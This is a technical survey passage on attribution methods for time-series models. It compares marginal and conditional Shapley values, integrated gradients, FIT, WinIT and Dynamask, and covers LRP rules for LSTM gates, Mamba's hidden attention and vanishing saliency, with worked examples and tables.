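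Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues prove that one ordering of the inputs and its reverse give exact attributions for every linear forecaster under squared error. With a single such pair, their estimates for DLinear were exact, while two unrelated random orderings, which take the same amount of computation, left relative errors of 30% to 67%. On nonlinear models, the paired estimator still had sampling error. With one pair, the error was 22% for an LSTM on the weather data and 175% for a Transformer on the exchange rates. With 64 pairs, these errors fell to about 3% and 26%. A researcher therefore cannot use an exact result on a linear model to determine how many samples a nonlinear one needs.

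*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) expands a model's output into effects of single inputs and joint effects of several inputs, and expresses fourteen attribution methods as different rules for dividing these effects among the inputs. A linear model has no joint effects, so it cannot be used to test whether a method divides them sensibly.

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agree on every linear model, but Ancona and colleagues show that they can disagree on a nonlinear one. Their example is the product $\max(x_1 - 1, 0) \times \max(x_2, 0)$, which rises from 0 at a baseline of zero to 2 at the point (2, 2). Integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to the first input and 0.5 to the second, which add up to 2. DeepLIFT, in the form they analyse, assigns 2 to each input, so its attributions total twice the actual change. Ancona and colleagues also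 compared methods on trained networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative. All the methods agreed on a shallow network that behaved almost linearly, but DeepLIFT and integrated gradients diverged on an LSTM, whose gates multiply signals together.

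## Direct and indirect dependence in autocorrelated series

In a linear model, a lag's score is its coefficient times its difference from the baseline, so a lag with a zero coefficient scores zero. Researchers disagree about whether such a lag should get a score for indirect dependence, which can arise when the series is autocorrelated, meaning that neighbouring values are correlated. In the earlier AR(1) example, the value two steps back has no weight in the forecast but is still correlated with it through the value in between.

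### Three models with two inputs

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, a preprint from July 2026, reduces the problem to a window of two values, the earlier $x_{t-2}$ and the later $x_{t-1}$, and three linear models:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_1 &= \beta x_{t-1},\\
f_2 &= \beta x_{t-1} + \gamma x_{t-2},\\
f_3 &= \beta x_{t-1} + \gamma\,(x_{t-1} - \delta x_{t-2}).
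\end{aligned}
$$

For $f_1$ and $f_2$, the series follows $x_{t-1} = \delta x_{t-2} + \varepsilon$ with standard normal noise. The series for $f_3$ has no noise, so $x_{t-1} = \delta x_{t-2}$ exactly. As in the earlier noise-free case, the bracketed term is always zero, so $f_3$ matches $f_1$ on every window that can occur, even though it gives $x_{t-2}$ a weight of $-\gamma\delta$.

The preprint sets two admissibility conditions for an attribution method:

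- C1, on-manifold evaluation: the scores depend only on how the model behaves on data that can occur. Two models that agree on all such data must receive identical scores. The "manifold" is the set of possible windows, which for $f_3$ is a line in the plane.
- C2, conditional separation: an input scores zero whenever it is independent of the forecast given all the other inputs.

Both conditions serve a stricter criterion called DAG-faithfulness. A directed acyclic graph (DAG) is a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. The model's graph has an arrow from an input to a forecast if the two remain dependent given all other inputs and all other forecasts. An explanation's graph has an arrow for every score above some threshold. The explanation is DAG-faithful if both graphs encode the same conditional independencies. Since every arrow runs from an input to a forecast, this means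 the two graphs must be identical.

Under these rules, the earlier value should score zero for $f_1$ and $f_3$ and more than zero for $f_2$. The preprint reports results for eleven methods on the three models, with one overall score for the earlier value in each case.

| Method | How it works | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ | Marked wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | estimates Shapley values by weighted regression | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 | $f_3$ |
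| TimeSHAP | adapts KernelSHAP to sequence models | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 | $f_3$ |
| ShapTime | adapts Shapley values to time steps | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 | $f_1$, $f_3$ |
| TS-MULE | fits a simple model to perturbed windows | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 | $f_1$, $f_3$ |
| Saliency | takes the size of the slope | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | $f_3$ |
| Integrated gradients | adds up slopes from the baseline | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | $f_3$ |
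| Temporal integrated gradients | extends integrated gradients to time series | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | $f_3$ |
| SmoothGrad | averages slopes over noisy copies of the window | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | $f_3$ |
| WinIT | removes blocks of time steps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | $f_2$ |
| FIT | measures how each new step shifts the prediction | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | $f_2$ |
| Dynamask | learns which values it can blur | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | none |

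Most of these numbers follow from the linear formulas. Saliency returns the absolute value of the coefficient, so $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\gamma\delta = 0.25$, which makes $\delta = 0.5$. Integrated gradients multiplies the coefficient by the input value. A standard normal variable has a mean absolute value of 0.80, which gives 0.40 for $f_2$ and 0.20 for $f_3$, as in the table. KernelSHAP and TS-MULE come within 0.02 of the same numbers. These methods therefore report the weight that $f_3$ places on the earlier value, which the preprint counts as an error.

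Some of the marks depend on tiny differences in score. TS-MULE fails on $f_1$ with a score of 0.01, while Dynamask passes on $f_2$ with the same score. With a threshold of 0.02, TS-MULE would pass on $f_1$ and Dynamask would miss the real dependence in $f_2$.

### Shapley values for an input the model ignores

The preprint also states a theorem that SHAP is not DAG-faithful in general. Its proof sketch uses a model like $f_1$ and claims that marginal and conditional Shapley values both give the earlier value a nonzero score. But the preprint's own table lists 0.00 for KernelSHAP, which suggests otherwise. The model has only two inputs, so the claim can be checked by hand.

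Suppose both inputs have mean zero. In the marginal version, knowing the earlier value reveals nothing about the later one, because the method draws the later value independently. The four values of $v$ are

$$v(\emptyset) = 0,\quad v(\{t-2\}) = 0,\quad v(\{t-1\}) = \beta x_{t-1},\quad v(\{t-2, t-1\}) = \beta x_{t-1}.$$

Adding the earlier value changes nothing in either order, so its marginal Shapley value is exactly zero.

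In the conditional version, the earlier value does help to predict the later one, and $v(\{t-2\})$ becomes $\mathbb{E}[\beta X_{t-1} \mid x_{t-2}] = \beta\delta x_{t-2}$. The other three values stay the same. The earlier value now contributes $\beta\delta x_{t-2}$ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so

$$R_{t-2} = \tfrac12\,\beta\delta\, x_{t-2}, \qquad R_{t-1} = \beta x_{t-1} - \tfrac12\,\beta\delta\, x_{t-2}.$$

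The proof therefore works only for conditional Shapley values. The theorem needs just one model on which SHAP fails, and for marginal Shapley values that model could be $f_3$, but only if one accepts C1. The name SHAP makes it easy to confuse the conditional and marginal versions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* points out that KernelSHAP's definition uses the conditional expectation while its algorithm samples from the marginal distribution. The KernelSHAP row in the table is therefore a test of the marginal version.

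The preprint's appendix has a different argument, based on how far the expected forecast moves when a single input becomes known. For the earlier value, this movement is proportional to $|\beta\delta|$ under $f_1$ and to $|\beta\delta + \gamma|$ under $f_2$. If $\gamma = -2\beta\delta$, the two are equal, and no threshold can separate $f_2$, which uses the earlier value, from $f_1$, which does not. The preprint extends this result to SHAP, but marginal Shapley values still separate the models, because the earlier value's score is 0 under $f_1$ and proportional to $|\gamma|$ under $f_2$. Conditional Shapley values do have the problem, though at a different $\gamma$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and a standard normal earlier value, their average sizes under the two models are equal at $\gamma \approx -1.06\,\beta\delta$. This is a good reason to avoid conditional Shapley values when the scores should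 reflect only direct dependence.

### When each input determines the other

The preprint's graph works as intended for $f_1$ and $f_2$. Given the later value, $f_1$ is constant and therefore independent of the earlier value, so the earlier value gets no arrow. But $f_2$ still varies with the earlier value through the term $\gamma x_{t-2}$, so the earlier value gets an arrow in that case.

The definition fails for $f_3$ because, without noise, the earlier and later values determine each other. Conditioning on either one fixes the forecast, so neither gets an arrow. The graph is therefore empty for $f_3$, as it is for $f_1$ and any other function of these two inputs, yet the preprint draws an arrow from the later value to the forecast. C2 has the same defect. It requires a score of zero for both inputs even though the forecast varies from window to window, so no method whose scores add up to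 the change in the forecast can meet it.

The data cannot break this tie, because the model $g = \beta\delta x_{t-2}$ also gives the same output as $f_1$ on every possible window, just as the forecasters $F_A$ and $F_B$ matched each other earlier. C1 requires $f_1$ and $g$ to receive the same scores. If all the credit goes to the later value, the explanation of $g$ is based on an input it does not use. Preferring the later value requires a reason other than the model's behaviour on possible data, such as how the function was written.

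Adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth also changes the answer. Every window is now possible in principle, so $f_1$ and $f_3$ no longer agree on all of them and C1 allows different scores. Given the later value, $f_3$ still varies slightly with the earlier one, so the arrow appears. The correct score for the earlier value under $f_3$ changes from zero to nonzero, although the forecasts of $f_1$ and $f_3$ typically differ by less than a millionth.

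The graph's definition has a separate flaw when a model forecasts several steps, because it also conditions on the other forecasts. In the AR(3) example, the newest value had a weight of 0.4 in the first forecast and 0.16 in the second. The other inputs and the second forecast are enough to calculate the newest value, and from it the first forecast. The definition therefore removes the arrow from the newest value to the first forecast, despite the weight of 0.4. C2 avoids this flaw because it conditions only on the other inputs.

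### How FIT, WinIT and Dynamask work

According to the preprint, FIT, WinIT and Dynamask come closest to meeting C1 and C2 because they replace a removed value with a plausible one instead of a constant. All three give the earlier value a score of zero for $f_1$ and $f_3$, but their scores for $f_2$, where the dependence is real, are 0, 0 and 0.01.

#### FIT

*What went wrong and when?* (2020) introduced FIT, which scores observations by how much they shift the model's predicted distribution when they arrive. For a set of variables $S$ at step $t$, the score is

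$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first term is the whole shift in the prediction when step $t$ arrives. The second is the part that remains unexplained if only the variables in $S$ arrive. To estimate the second term, FIT uses a recurrent generator trained on the data to draw values for the missing variables, given the past and $S$, and runs the model on them. If $S$ accounts for the whole shift, the second term is zero and $S$ gets full credit.

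Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* that FIT scores an observation using only the prediction made at the same time step. It can therefore miss a value that affects only a later prediction. When Leung and colleagues added a delay between the signal and the label change, FIT's AUPRC was 0.002.

#### WinIT

Leung and colleagues designed WinIT to capture such delays. Like occlusion of neighbouring steps, it removes a variable over a whole block of steps, because later values carry much of the same information. Let $i_a^b$ be the change in the prediction at step $b$ when the variable is missing from step $a$ to step $b$. The score of step $a$ is

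$$I(a,b) = i_a^b - i_{a+1}^b ,$$

and for $a = b$ it is just $i_b^b$. A generator fills in the missing block using only observations from before step $a$. If the signal that changed the prediction sits at step $a$, removing the longer block destroys it and removing the shorter one does not, so the difference is large. WinIT then averages each step's scores over a window of later predictions.

A perfect generator would not produce the zeros in the table. In the noise-free series, if only the later value is missing, the generator reconstructs it exactly from the earlier one and the forecast does not change. The later value then scores zero and the earlier one scores $|\beta\delta x_{t-2}|$ under both $f_1$ and $f_3$. This satisfies C1 but is the reverse of the preprint's answer. In the noisy series with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = \delta = 0.5$, the earlier value's average score would be about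 0.09 for $f_1$ and 0.33 for $f_2$. WinIT would detect the real dependence but also give a smaller score for the indirect one.

The length of the window may explain the zeros. The earlier value is the first step, so a generator has no past values from which to predict a replacement, and FIT has no previous prediction to compare against. Software that skipped the first step would return zero for every model. Whatever the cause, a program that always returned zero would get the same results as FIT and WinIT, so their correct results on $f_1$ and $f_3$ are not evidence that they can tell direct from indirect dependence.

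#### Dynamask

Dynamask, from *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021), learns a number $m$ between 0 and 1 for each input and uses these numbers as the scores. It mixes each value with an average $\bar{x}$ of the same variable at neighbouring steps,

$$x^{\text{new}} = m\,x + (1 - m)\,\bar{x}.$$

The average can cover past steps, future steps or both. With an average over past steps, as in *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024), a mask value near 1 means the current measurement matters, and a value near 0 means the recent average would work equally well. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) describes the training objective as a preservation game, which masks as much of the input as possible while keeping the prediction close to the original. A penalty pushes most mask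 values towards zero.

A mask value thus depends on how an input compares with the others and does not measure the size of its effect. Suppose that $f_2$ has $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, that the penalty allows Dynamask to keep only one of the two values, and that $\bar{x}$ is their average. Replacing either value with $\bar{x}$ moves it by half the gap between them. Replacing the later one changes the forecast twice as much, so Dynamask keeps it and blurs the earlier one. The earlier value then scores close to zero despite its coefficient of 0.5, which would account for the 0.01.

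Smoothing can also produce a window that cannot occur. With $\delta = 0.5$ and no noise, the value 2 must be followed by 1. Replacing the 1 with the average, 1.5, breaks this rule and changes the forecast by 0.5 under $f_1$ but by 0.75 under $f_3$. Dynamask therefore does not satisfy C1 in general, even though its score for $f_3$ rounds to 0.00.

### True to the model or true to the data

The disagreement over $f_3$ predates this preprint and also arises outside time series. One side wants attributions to describe the function the model computes, including on inputs that never occur, while the other wants them to describe only how the model behaves on realistic data.

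#### The case for the function

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal Shapley values with an example close to $f_1$. Two inputs are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model returns the first. Conditional Shapley values give the second input $x_1/2 - 1/4$, which is never zero, while marginal ones give it exactly zero. Their argument is causal. They distinguish a person's income from the number typed into the income field, because only the typed number causes the program's output. To measure its effect, one sets that field and leaves the other fields at their usual joint distribution, as marginal Shapley values do. This doesn't require knowing how income relates to age in the real world.

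Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, turn this requirement into an axiom called Dummy, under which an input that never changes the output must score zero. They fitted a linear model of diabetes progression in which seven of the ten features had zero coefficients, and conditional Shapley values gave those seven nonzero scores. In a fairness audit, such a score could make a model appear to use a feature it ignores.

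The conditional version is fragile in practice. The simplest way to estimate a conditional expectation is to average over training examples that match the known values exactly. If no other example shares any value with the one being explained, the first feature in each order gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data had this effect. Looser matching helps, but the scores then depend on how loose it is.

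#### The case for the data

On the other side, Sarpong and Commey report Aas, Jullum and Løland's argument that marginal values can be implausibly large for highly correlated features because they rely on inputs the data never contain. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, add that a neural network is not trained on such inputs, so its output on them could be anything. They also observe that a developer can rewrite a model to hide its use of an input, as $f_3$ rewrites $f_1$. If the other features determine a person's sex, the developer can substitute that relation into the model so that it never reads the sex field but makes the same decisions.

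Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for using sex as an input. The new network made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data. The marginal Shapley value of sex fell to zero, which reflects that changing the entry for sex would no longer affect the network's output. The conditional values of the two networks remained similar, which reflects that the new network still treats men and women in the data much as the old one did.

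Another experiment by Frye and colleagues has a known answer. Each data point has 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden binary value, but in outliers the first five readings follow the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, separated outliers from normal points perfectly. They counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features had the five highest scores. Marginal values were wrong for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, and conditional values were wrong far less often. The known answer comes from the process that generated the outliers, so the test does not show which features the forest relied on.

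#### Two experiments with opposite results

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* reports one experiment that favours marginal Shapley values and one that favours conditional Shapley values. In the first, a logistic regression predicted loan defaults, and hypothetical applicants reset their features to the average one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. Their predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by marginal values. In the second, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response, and a sparse linear model predicted it. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes because they spread credit among correlated genes, including ones that the model had dropped.

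Each experiment uses a measure that favors the method that scores best in it. Resetting one feature at a time is an intervention on the model, and marginal values for a linear model are exactly the effects of such interventions, whereas finding the causal genes is a question about the data. Changing the model also helped in the gene experiment. Marginal values recovered more of the causal genes from a model with a penalty that spreads weight over correlated genes than from the sparse model.

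#### Attempts at a compromise

Later methods combine the two approaches. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) still intervenes on inputs but evaluates the model only where data can occur. The paper proposes this because marginal values change with the model's behaviour outside the data, and conditional values change with the distribution of the features. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) uses both the model and the density of the data, and weakens the Dummy axiom so that an input must score zero only if neither the output nor the density depends on it. In an autocorrelated series the density depends on every lag, so the weakened axiom does not require the earlier value to score zero under $f_1$.

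Researchers have not settled the question since. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and omits the marginal one, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops confidence intervals for the conditional version. However, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws every absent feature independently, although this variant produces the most unrealistic inputs.

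### How each position marks $f_3$

For the noise-free series with mean zero, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = \delta = 0.5$, both $f_1$ and $f_3$ forecast 1 from the window in which 2 is followed by 1.

| Answer key | $f_1$, later value | $f_1$, earlier value | $f_3$, later value | $f_3$, earlier value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Conditional Shapley | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
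| Asymmetric Shapley, earlier value first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The preprint's marks | above 0 | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| C2 as written | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The marginal row describes the function, so it differs between the two models. The conditional row describes behaviour on possible data and is the same for both, as C1 requires, but it splits the credit equally because each input carries the same information. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) uses causal knowledge to avoid that equal split. If the earlier value determines the later one, it counts only the orders that add the earlier value first, so that value receives all the credit. So even people who care only about possible data disagree about whether the earlier value should score zero.

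Conditional scores also depend on which inputs the researcher lists as features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* shows that dropping a redundant input changes the scores of the others, although the model's predictions stay the same. Here, leaving out the earlier value would raise the later value's score from 0.5 to 1.

Average absolute scores can hide these differences. The preprint reports absolute scores, and for $f_3$ the earlier value averages 0.20 under both the marginal and conditional versions. But in the window above, its marginal score is −0.5 and its conditional score is +0.5.

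The preprint applies both standards. For synthetic data, it counts any nonzero score for the earlier value under $f_3$ as an error. For real data, it proposes to check a missing arrow by changing the input while holding the rest of the window fixed. The forecast should then stay the same. Under $f_3$, the missing arrow fails this check, because raising the earlier value by 1 lowers the forecast by 0.25. The nonzero scores that KernelSHAP and integrated gradients give the earlier value are therefore wrong by the first standard but right by the second.

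Benchmark designers therefore have to state which standard their ground truth follows. Zhao and colleagues state that TempShap uses the marginal version, with the training mean as the baseline. This choice affected their results, since TempShap's advantage in ranking inputs for deletion did not persist when they replaced the deleted values with conditional estimates instead of means.

Simulating the series with substantial noise removes part of the problem. Windows then regularly fall away from the line, where $f_1$ and $f_3$ make visibly different forecasts, so both sides can treat $f_1$ and $f_3$ as different models. The dispute over indirect dependence remains, because under $f_1$ the marginal version still gives the earlier value a score of zero, while the conditional version gives it $\tfrac12\beta\delta x_{t-2}$.

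## Why gated recurrent networks have no fixed lag weights

A linear recurrence has one fixed weight for each lag $k$, $CA^{k-1}B$, because every update multiplies the hidden state by the same matrix $A$. An LSTM multiplies its cell state by a forget gate that depends on the data, so no single list of weights applies to every input window.

### Unrolling the LSTM cell

Start with an empty cell, $c_0 = 0$, and substitute the cell-state equation into itself. After $T$ steps,

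$$c_T = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \big(f_T \odot f_{T-1} \odot \dots \odot f_{T-k+2}\big) \odot i_{T+1-k} \odot \tilde{c}_{T+1-k}.$$

The term for lag $k$ contains $k-1$ forget gates, one for each later step, so the term for the newest observation contains none. The network then applies tanh to the whole sum and multiplies the result by the output gate, giving $h_T = o_T \odot \tanh(c_T)$.

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, unroll the cell this way to find out how LRP spreads relevance over time. They simplify the network so that the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ depends only on the current input. With their preferred rule for gates, the relevance of a past step is then what that step added to the cell, multiplied by all the later forget gates and by a factor common to all steps.

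In a full LSTM, the candidate and all three gates also read $h_{t-1}$, which carries traces of older observations. Each term of the sum therefore belongs to a candidate that can combine information from several observations. Recording every gate during a run is enough to write out the sum exactly, but not to determine how much each observation contributed to each term.

A cell with one unit is enough to show how the weights move. Let the forget gate be $f_t = \sigma(2x_t)$, let the candidate be $x_t$ itself, and leave out the other gates:

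$$c_t = \sigma(2x_t)\,c_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad c_3 = x_3 + f_3 x_2 + f_3 f_2 x_1 .$$

| Window, oldest value first | Weight at lag 1 | Weight at lag 2 | Weight at lag 3 | Output $c_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 2.66 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1, −1, −1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.01 | −1.10 |

The oldest value is 1 in all three windows, yet its weight ranges from 0.78 to 0.01.

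Each input after the first affects the output both as content entering the cell and through the gate. Between the first two windows, the middle value changes from 1 to −1 and the output falls by 2.43. Of this drop, 1.76 comes from the content, because the value now enters the cell with a minus sign instead of a plus sign. The other 0.67 comes from the gate, which drops from 0.88 to 0.12 and discards most of the oldest value.

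The two effects can have opposite signs. If the oldest value were −10 and the other two were 1, the middle value would still have a weight of 0.88 as content. But increasing it slightly would lower the output, with a slope of −0.97, because the cell would keep more of the −10.

In this cell the gates depend only on the current input, so the output is still linear in the oldest value. It stops being linear when the gate also depends on the previous state, because the oldest value then affects its own weight. With $f_t = \sigma(2x_t + c_{t-1})$, the weight at lag 3 is 0.93 for the window 1, 1, 1 and 0.66 for the window −1, 1, 1.

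### One gate under different methods

With a single gate, every attribution method can be worked out by hand. Let the output be $F = \sigma(x_1)\,x_2$, where the earlier input $x_1$ sets the gate. If $x_1 = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$ and $x_2 = 2$, the gate is $\sigma(x_1) = 0.9$ and the output is 1.8. At a baseline of zero for both inputs, the output is 0, but the gate is half open because $\sigma(0) = 0.5$.

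| Method | Earlier input $x_1$ (gate) | $x_2$ (signal) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.40 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 1.46 | 1.80 |
| Occlusion | 0.80 | 1.80 | 2.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.40 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| LRP, gates receive nothing | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The Shapley value uses the outputs for all four subsets of the inputs, which are $v(\emptyset) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = 0$, $v(\{2\}) = 0.5 \times 2 = 1$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 1.8$. The signal adds 1 on its own. The remaining 0.8 requires both inputs, so the Shapley value splits it equally, giving 0.4 to the earlier input and 1.4 in total to the signal.

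For integrated gradients, the score of the signal is $x_2$ times the average gate value as both inputs rise together from zero,

$$R_2 = 2\int_0^1 \sigma(\alpha s)\,d\alpha = 2\,\frac{\ln(1+e^s) - \ln 2}{s} = 2\,\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 9} \approx 1.46,$$

and completeness leaves 0.34 for the earlier input. That is less than its Shapley value because the gate does most of its opening early on the path, while the signal is still small. The split of the joint effect therefore depends on the shape of the sigmoid.

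Resetting the gate to 0.5 lowers the output by 0.8, and removing the signal lowers it by 1.8. The 0.8 depends on both the gate and the signal, so occlusion counts it twice.

At the observed point, the sigmoid's slope is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, so gradient times input assigns the earlier input $2.20 \times 0.09 \times 2 \approx 0.40$. This matches the Shapley value only by coincidence. If the gate were at 0.99, the Shapley value of the earlier input would rise to 0.49, while gradient times input would fall to 0.09. Saturated gates have the same effect in LSTMs with hand-set weights.

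The last row uses a rule that Arras and colleagues call LRP-all, which assigns all the relevance at a product to the signal. They argue that a gate controls the flow of information but is not itself information, and support this with a Taylor expansion. The expansion requires a nearby point where the product is zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so at the nearest such point the signal is zero and the gate is unchanged. The expansion therefore assigns all the relevance to the signal.

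LRP-all thus corresponds to a baseline that keeps the gate's input at its observed value and sets the signal to zero, like the baseline (1, 0) in the earlier table for $x_1 x_2$. Under that baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients would also give 0 and 1.8. This correspondence requires separate inputs for the gate and the signal. In an LSTM, the same observation feeds both the gate and the candidate, so no replacement of inputs can reproduce the rule by keeping the observed value for one and using zero for the other.

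A bias in the gate also changes the scores. Suppose a second network has $s = 1 + 0.545\,x_1$. On the same window, it has the same gate value (0.9) and output (1.8) as the first network. But its gate's baseline value is 0.73 instead of 0.5, so the Shapley value of the earlier input is 0.17 instead of 0.40.

#### Other rules for products

Arras and colleagues compare LRP-all with three alternatives. LRP-half splits the relevance equally between the gate and the signal, so each scores 0.9 in the example. LRP-prop splits it in proportion to the inputs to their activation functions, here 2.20 and 2, which gives 0.94 and 0.86. LRP-abs uses the absolute values of those inputs instead.

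LRP-prop becomes unstable when the two values nearly cancel. With $x_2 = -2$, the output is −1.8 and the denominator is 0.20, so the scores are about −20 for the gate and +18 for the signal. Arras and colleagues had to add a stabilizing constant of 0.2 to this rule, compared with 0.001 for the other rules.

They tested all four rules on an LSTM that rates the sentiment of film reviews, deleting up to five words in order of relevance. LRP-all performed about as well as occlusion, while the other three did little better than random deletion. This supports using LRP-all to find influential words, but a deletion test cannot confirm that gates should get a score of exactly zero. Arithmetic tasks with known answers allow a stricter comparison.

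### Gates set by the inputs alone

Selective state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, lie between linear recurrences and LSTMs. They keep the linear update but compute its matrices anew from the input at each step:

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t .$$

Because the matrices do not depend on the hidden state, one can write out the weight of every past input as soon as the inputs are known. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, do this by unrolling the update:

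$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = C_t\,\bar{A}_t \bar{A}_{t-1} \cdots \bar{A}_{j+1}\,\bar{B}_j .$$

A linear recurrence with constant matrices has fixed lag weights. In Mamba, $\bar{A}_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ is a fixed diagonal matrix and the step size $\Delta_t$ depends on the input. The product of the later $\bar{A}_t$, which scales a past input's contribution, is therefore the exponential of $A$ times the sum of the later step sizes. For a single state with $A = -1$ and nine later steps of size 0.1, a past input keeps 41% of its strength. If one of those nine inputs produces a step size of 3, the past input keeps only 2%.

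Ali and colleagues call the table of weights $\alpha$ a hidden attention matrix, after the attention weights of a transformer. This matrix is exact only for one channel of one layer. A Mamba block also contains a short convolution, nonlinear activations and a further multiplicative gate, and a model stacks many blocks. To get one map for a whole network, they average the matrices over channels, which loses the exactness of each matrix, then add the identity matrix for the connections that skip a layer, and multiply the results across layers.

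The weights also cover only one of the two ways an input acts. An input $x_j$ contributes $\alpha_{t,j} x_j$ as content, but it also helps determine $\Delta_j$ and therefore the weights of all earlier inputs.

#### Doubled relevance and its repair

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) identifies three places in Mamba where gradient times input stops adding up to the output: the activation function SiLU, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid of the same input; the input-dependent matrices; and the gate that multiplies the output of the recurrence. In the first two cases, the derivative has an extra term for the effect of the input on the sigmoid or on the matrices. The paper's fix is to treat the sigmoid and the matrices as constants during the backward pass. For the recurrence, this leaves only the content terms.

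At the multiplicative gate, the total doubles. Once the other repairs are in place, both factors are linear in the input, say $z_A = ax$ and $z_B = bx$. Their product is $y = abx^2$, and gradient times input gives

$$x\,\frac{dy}{dx} = 2abx^2 = 2y .$$

The repair treats half of the product as a constant, $y = \tfrac12 z_A z_B + \tfrac12 [z_A z_B]_{\text{const}}$, which leaves the output unchanged and halves the gradient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the sum of the attributions with the output for a language model with 130 million parameters and for an image classifier. The sums for gradient times input were often far from the output. The sums for MambaLRP were close to it, and they trace the remaining gap to bias terms.

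Each factor now receives half the relevance. This is the LRP-half rule, which did badly on the sentiment LSTM. But Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that for Mamba it worked better than treating one factor as a constant. The position of the gates may explain the difference. Mamba applies this gate once per block, after the recurrence, while an LSTM applies a forget gate at every step. In an LSTM, LRP-half would therefore leave only 1/1,024 of the relevance on the direct path through the cell after ten steps. Checking that the relevances sum to the output cannot show which rule is better, since 0 and 1.8 have the same sum as 0.9 and 0.9.

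### Vanishing saliency

The product of forget gates also affects gradients. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the slope for an early input as a chain of step-to-step derivatives. They drop the terms that contain recurrent weight matrices, on the grounds that these fade when the largest eigenvalue is below 1, and keep

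$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot \big(1-\tanh^2(c_t)\big) \odot f_t .$$

This counts the output gate and the slope of the tanh at every step, although the cell state passes from one step to the next without either of them. Livi (2026), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, differentiates the hidden state and the cell state together. If one again drops the terms with weight matrices, the result is

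$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial c_t} \approx o_T \odot \big(1-\tanh^2(c_T)\big) \odot f_T \odot f_{T-1} \odot \dots \odot f_{t+1} .$$

With forget gates at 0.95, output gates at 0.5 and tanh slopes of 0.8, the gradient falls to 0.00006 after ten steps under the first formula, but only to 0.24 under the second. The learned forget gates therefore determine how fast saliency fades, and if they stay at 1, it does not fade through the cell at all.

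#### Moving the informative steps

To test the effect, Ismail and colleagues followed their 2020 benchmark and generated windows of Gaussian noise, 100 variables by 100 steps, each containing a box of cells with a signal of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The box covered roughly the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. They measured the overlap between saliency and input with a weighted Jaccard similarity, which compares each cell's saliency with the absolute value of its input. It adds up the smaller of the two values in every cell and divides the total by the sum of the larger ones.

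| Network | Early box: accuracy, overlap | Middle box: accuracy, overlap | Late box: accuracy, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| LSTM with mean pooling | 99.9%, 0.007 | 100%, 0.038 | 99.9%, 0.033 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

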